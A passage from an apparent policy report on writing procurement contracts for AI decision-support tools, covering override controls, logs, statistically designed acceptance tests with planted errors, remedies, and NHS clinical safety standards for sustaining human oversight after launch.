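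O'Connell, in *Beyond the Buzzwords*, views model clauses more favourably, as building blocks that procurement officers turn into technical specifications, award criteria and contract terms. No drafter could fill in one annex for both a fraud score and a mammography system, but O'Connell also asks how buyers can make the clauses measurable, and leaves the question largely open. Sanchez-Graells wants a library of developed options for each annex, and also an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI.

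Buyers can write much of the detail missing from an override clause themselves, though this will not give a small council more bargaining power over a large supplier. A buyer that sets its requirements before inviting bids can ask each bidder to demonstrate an override on sample cases.

### The screen and the override control

For a fraud score, the specification could require the screen to show the claim form, payslips and payment history beside the score, so that a caseworker can check the score against them without opening another program. It could also require a setting that hides the score until the caseworker records a provisional decision. The agency could switch this setting on in a random 5% of cases to measure over-reliance on the score.

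The specification also has to define what an override undoes. By the time a caseworker releases a payment, a high score may have triggered a letter to the claimant and a warning to the housing office. If the override releases only the payment, the letter and the warning still stand. The supplier should list everywhere the output goes, and the buyer can then override 20 dummy claims and check what happens to each one.

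Staff may need options besides accepting or rejecting an AI output. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for describing human oversight, gives an example in which radiologists can override or ignore an output, look at part of an image again, seek a second opinion or escalate an urgent case. A caseworker who is unsure about a score needs to be able to suspend its effect while she asks a colleague.

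The software should sometimes withhold its own output. Liu and Liu propose recording what a system may do and under what conditions, with controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend its actions when those conditions are not met. For example, if the tax data did not arrive overnight, the fraud system could withhold its scores and avoid freezing any payments until the data arrived.

### Reasons, training and logs

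A record of why staff overrode an output helps the buyer find faults, but asking for reasons only when staff disagree makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital imaging system that keeps this work small by using a fixed list of questions. Clinicians can agree or disagree with a result and correct its label, but only those who give a negative rating have to answer the questions.

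A benefits agency could remove this difference by asking for a one-tap reason with every decision. If 20 caseworkers decide 400 claims a day and each tap takes five seconds, this takes about 33 minutes a day, or 100 seconds per person. The list of reasons needs an "other" option with a text box, and someone has to read what staff write there. Polish counsellors had no way to record homelessness, so they chose untrue answers.

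When an AI system's output materially affects care, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system's version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation, so that someone can reconstruct the decision later. The review also warns against "indiscriminate defensive documentation".

For staff training, the buyer can ask for a set of closed cases that includes the kinds of error the system is known to make. The supplier is best placed to provide these cases and should add new ones when an update changes how the system fails.

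Logs need more detail than the standard terms require. Clause 40.8 of the Digital Transformation Agency's template lists the AI's decisions and outputs but not staff overrides, so a supplier could comply with a log that can't be used to count overrides. The PACS-AI platform records clinicians' interactions along with the inputs, outputs, times and model version, so a fuller log is feasible.

For the fraud score, each log entry should contain the case number, model version, score, time of display, any provisional decision, final decision and reason. The case number lets the agency add the right answer after an appeal or audit. Clause 40.8 guarantees access to the logs only during the contract period, so the agency should also require regular copies in a format it can use without the supplier's software.

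### An acceptance test with planted errors

An acceptance test checks whether a system meets the agreed criteria before the buyer accepts it. Part of the test can be purely technical, such as checking that an override releases a payment and appears in the log. If either check fails, the supplier is clearly at fault. If staff miss wrong scores during the test, it is harder to hold the supplier responsible, because the cause could be a confusing screen or too little time allowed by the agency.

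The Australian template's optional testing clause has two versions that suit these different tests. In one, the supplier must meet acceptance criteria by a set date, and the buyer may end the contract if the supplier fails. In the other, the buyer may decide after testing not to continue, and owes only the payments that fell due before the testing completion date. A buyer could adapt the template to use the first version for technical requirements and the second for the staff test. It could then leave after the staff test without proving whose fault the result was.

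Suppose the agency will accept a system only if staff accept no more than 30% of wrong scores. In a test with 30 planted errors, they accept 12, or 40%. That looks like a failure, but a test this small leaves a lot of room for chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, and the Wilson method works well for percentages:

Interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

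Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96.

| Planted errors | Accepted | Rate | 95% interval | Compared with the 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% | Could be on either side |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 33% to 47% | Above it |

With 30 errors, the supplier could reasonably argue that the staff had an unlucky day. With 200, that argument is much weaker.

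The contract must also define what counts as a pass. If the whole confidence interval must lie below 30%, staff can accept at most 4 errors in a test of 30, or 47 in a test of 200. The smaller test costs less to run but is much harder to pass. In the 200-error test, accepting 73 or more would put the whole interval above the limit. Anything from 48 to 72 would be inconclusive, and the parties could agree to extend the test.

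These calculations treat every answer as independent, but an unusually trusting caseworker may accept most of the errors she sees. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *r* is the correlation between one person's answers. If 20 caseworkers see ten errors each and *r* is 0.1, the 200 answers are worth about 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 31% and 50%. Testing more people with fewer errors each would narrow the interval.

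A realistic test needs many cases because errors must be rare enough not to put people on their guard. If one score in 20 is wrong, the agency needs 4,000 claims to include 200 errors. Twenty caseworkers, each deciding 20 claims a day, would take ten working days. That fits within the 45-day default for acceptance tests mentioned in the Australian template, but it takes a lot of staff time. If one score in five were wrong, a test with 200 errors would take two and a half days, but the agency would learn less about ordinary work. A large benefits agency could justify the longer test, but a small council might need to share one with other councils buying the same product.

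### Testing responses to right advice

The test also needs correct scores and a limit on how many of them staff may reject. Otherwise, staff could pass by rejecting every score. The next table compares two hypothetical screens, each tested with 200 wrong scores and 200 correct ones. The lower rows show what would happen to 1,000 claims if the system were correct 90% of the time.

| | Plain screen | Screen with a strong warning |
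|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores accepted, of 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Right scores rejected, of 200 | 4 | 20 |
| Errors corrected, per 1,000 claims | 60 | 80 |
| Right answers spoiled, per 1,000 claims | 18 | 90 |
| Change in right decisions compared with the AI alone | +42 | −10 |

Only the screen with the warning passes the 30% test, but staff make more correct decisions overall with the plain screen. The warning makes them reject so many correct scores that it fails the break-even condition.

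The test should also contain fraudulent claims that the system failed to flag, and a comparison group should decide the same claims without the AI. The comparison would help the supplier if staff in that group missed the same problems.

### Keeping planted errors away from real decisions

Planted errors are safest in closed cases. The agency can copy old claims for which it has established the right answer, remove the claimants' names, and load the copies into a test version of the system that cannot send letters or stop payments. A hospital can do the same with archived scans.

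The PACS-AI platform also runs each new model in "silent mode" before clinicians see its results. This can show how often the model is wrong on the hospital's own patients, which the buyer needs to know for the break-even calculation. Silent mode cannot measure over-reliance because clinicians don't see the output, so the buyer also needs a staff test.

After launch, an agency may want to plant a few errors among live claims, where staff behave most naturally. The supplier would then have to build in a way to hold those cases:

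1. A small team outside the office chooses the claims and keeps the true scores in a separate register.
2. The software blocks every effect of the caseworker's decision, including letters and transfers of data.
3. As soon as she has decided, it shows her the true score, and she decides the claim again.
4. At the end of each day, the team checks that it has withdrawn every planted score, and stops the exercise if any block has failed.

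Staff should know that the agency plants errors in some cases, but not which ones. A planted error might delay the claimant's decision by a few hours, which is tolerable for a routine review but not for an emergency payment. For the same reason, a hospital should not plant errors in the scan of a patient who is waiting for treatment.

### Reports and remedies

A monthly report should give the results of independent checks on a random sample of accepted and overridden outputs. The agency can break these results down by model version and by group of claimants to see whether staff correct errors less often for some people than for others. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the things to monitor after launch. A jump in the rate from 5% to 15% after an update is worth investigating, but the contract should not set a target for it, because a supplier paid to keep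 overrides low would have a reason to make the override button harder to find.

Updates can invalidate an earlier test. The agency could set aside 1,000 closed claims and run them through the old and new versions. If more than, say, 20 results change, it would repeat the staff test before switching. The clauses from the Society for Computers and Law include a duty to return to an earlier version if the AI malfunctions.

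The remedy should depend on what the supplier controls. The Australian template covers service credits (price reductions for missing agreed service levels), a "cure plan" for performance problems, and termination. An agency could claim a credit for incomplete logs. If the override function breaks, automatic payment freezes should also stop until the supplier repairs it. If staff accept too many wrong scores, the supplier could redesign the screen and the agency could test it again. An automatic fine in that case would encourage the supplier to blame the agency's workload, which may be the cause.

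### Terms only the employer can supply

Davy van de Sande and colleagues set four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI in a commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises. Clinicians must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. The employer has to give them that time and authority.

The agency's written instructions should give caseworkers the same authority that they have in the software. If caseworkers may release any payment after reading the file, they should not need a manager's approval. If the agency wants a second opinion on large payments, it should ask for one whether or not the caseworker agrees with the score.

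A rule against penalising reasonable overrides needs to define "reasonable". An override could count as reasonable if the caseworker read the file and recorded evidence that could support her decision. Reviewers would judge her on what she knew then, even if the claim later proved fraudulent. The rule should also limit the use of logs and planted-error test results in disciplinary cases, or staff may start deciding cases in ways that protect their statistics. It need not protect someone who repeatedly overrides scores without opening the files.

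Staff need enough time to check every claim the system flags. Suppose a system flags 600 claims a week for scoring above a threshold, and each takes 25 minutes to check properly. That is 250 hours of work. Five caseworkers with 30 hours a week each for checking can get through 360 claims. The agency can hire four more people, or it can raise the threshold so that the system flags only 360. A higher threshold will let some fraud through, but the agency would probably have missed much of it if staff had rushed through all 600 claims. The contract should therefore let the agency change the threshold without paying for a new version.

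### A hospital purchase in England

England has two clinical safety standards that can help a hospital with these terms. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, including decision support, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. Hospitals must assess and manage the risks of putting the system into use.

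A hospital has the right to ask for the manufacturer's safety case report, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises the NHS on adopting AI. The report lists the risks, the controls built into the product and any controls the manufacturer has transferred to the hospital.

A supplier of fracture-detection software might list missed fractures as a risk and transfer the control, "a clinician reviews every X-ray", to the hospital. That review may not catch the software's misses. British mammography readers detected fewer of the cancers that their AI had missed when they used the AI than when they read without it. The hospital's own safety case should therefore state how much time clinicians will have for this review and include results from a test on archived X-rays, some with fractures that the software missed.

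The legal force of the standards is changing. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as legally required. NHS England states the duty more precisely, saying that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Amendments to the underlying law, in force since July 2025, replaced that duty with "must comply", and since February 2026 the law can also bind IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers for future revisions of the standards. Its consultation on those revisions closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. In the meantime, a hospital can make compliance a contractual duty.

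NHS guidance also covers AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Scribes are not always decision support, but a clinician who approves a draft without reading it makes much the same mistake as one who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists automation bias as a risk to mitigate. It tells organisations to have users review and approve outputs before further action, and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A hospital buying a scribe now should use the third version, which NHS England published on 29 July 2026.

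Requiring approval also raises the question of who pays for a mistake. Another NHS guide, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, suggests ending AI-assisted letters with a statement that a professional has reviewed the letter and "takes responsibility for the content". The patient then knows whom to ask about the content. A supplier may want a similar sentence in its licence, leaving every final decision to the clinician. That sentence could help the supplier avoid paying for faults in its software, as happened in the Alabama case.

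The second version of the scribing guidance warns that an NHS trust cannot delegate its duty of care to the patient, so it may remain liable even when a supplier is at fault. The guidance recommends that the contract clearly allocate responsibilities and liability. The hospital could accept that clinicians make the final decision, but add that their approval does not relieve the supplier of liability for defects, misleading performance claims or errors that a competent clinician could not have detected from the information available. Records of why a clinician overrode the AI may also help, since mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged.

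*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a 46-item checklist developed from AI projects at George Eliot Hospital NHS Trust in England, mainly a fracture detector and a system for prostate MRI scans. The paper reports that staff had no clear route for resolving disagreements with the fracture AI, and that automation bias was a risk in borderline cases. The checklist requires such a route, along with training on when to override and criteria for stopping the system.

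The team then scored both projects as they stood at launch or at the start of the pilot. Each had all the items on information governance and 80% of those on procurement and liability. But the fracture detector had only 40% of the items on monitoring and stopping, and the prostate system had 20%. Across all 46 items, the fracture detector would score 76%, which looks adequate despite the gaps in monitoring. Some items, such as criteria for stopping the system, should therefore be conditions for launch rather than just part of an average. The percentages are rough because people familiar with the projects did the scoring, without independent raters.

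### Oversight after launch

The weak scores for monitoring fit a wider pattern. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, but the review can't show that. The studies may have left out oversight arrangements that existed, and clinicians may have kept correcting the AI informally. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were chosen at random, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with up to about a quarter of deployments having it.

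*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes at least one counterexample, an AI agent built into electronic health records that combines technical monitoring and live feedback from clinicians in a single continuous system. Its developers also consider such arrangements rare. In another review, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, only five of 18 studies reported using a formal framework to plan the introduction of AI. A buyer should therefore not assume that the clinicians who helped test a system will keep monitoring it. The contract and the hospital's own plans need to name who will monitor it and give them paid time to do so.

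### A specimen specification

The following terms for a fraud score are examples, not legal wording. An agency would have to choose its own figures and take legal advice.

| Requirement | How the agency checks it | If the requirement is not met |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the claim file beside the score and can hide the score until the caseworker records a provisional decision | Five caseworkers complete ten test claims each | The agency does not accept the system |
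| A caseworker can override any score in two clicks, which reverses all its listed effects within an hour | The agency traces 20 dummy claims | No acceptance; after launch, automatic freezes stop until the supplier repairs the fault |
| Every decision, whether it follows the score or not, asks for a one-tap reason | The agency times the step, which should take about five seconds | The supplier revises the screen |
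| The supplier provides training cases that include the system's known errors, and updates them | The agency compares the cases with the supplier's list of known errors | Service credit |
| The log links each score and model version to the provisional and final decisions, with the reason | The agency matches 100 log entries to its case records | No acceptance; after launch, service credit |
| Staff accept at most 47 of 200 wrong scores and reject at most 10 of 200 right ones | Staff decide closed claims at their normal pace | Redesign and one retest, after which the agency may leave |
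| An update changes at most 20 results in a fixed set of 1,000 claims | The agency runs both versions | The old version stays until staff pass a new test |
| Agency's own duty: caseworkers may override without penalty if they record evidence, and check at most 72 high scores a week | Monthly workload report and staff survey | The agency adds staff or raises the threshold |

The last row belongs in the agency's instructions to its staff, not in the contract. The limit of 72 assumes 30 hours a week at 25 minutes per claim.

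There is little evidence on whether public bodies enforce such terms. The model clauses and NHS documents give no example of a public body rejecting a system, withholding payment or ending a contract because staff could not override an output. This may still have happened, since the clauses are recent and parties often settle contract disputes privately. The nearest evidence comes from 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 on the standards DCB0129 and DCB0160. Participants, who included manufacturers and clinical safety officers, consistently said that the existing ways of securing compliance were insufficient and asked for clearer consequences when organisations ignore the standards.
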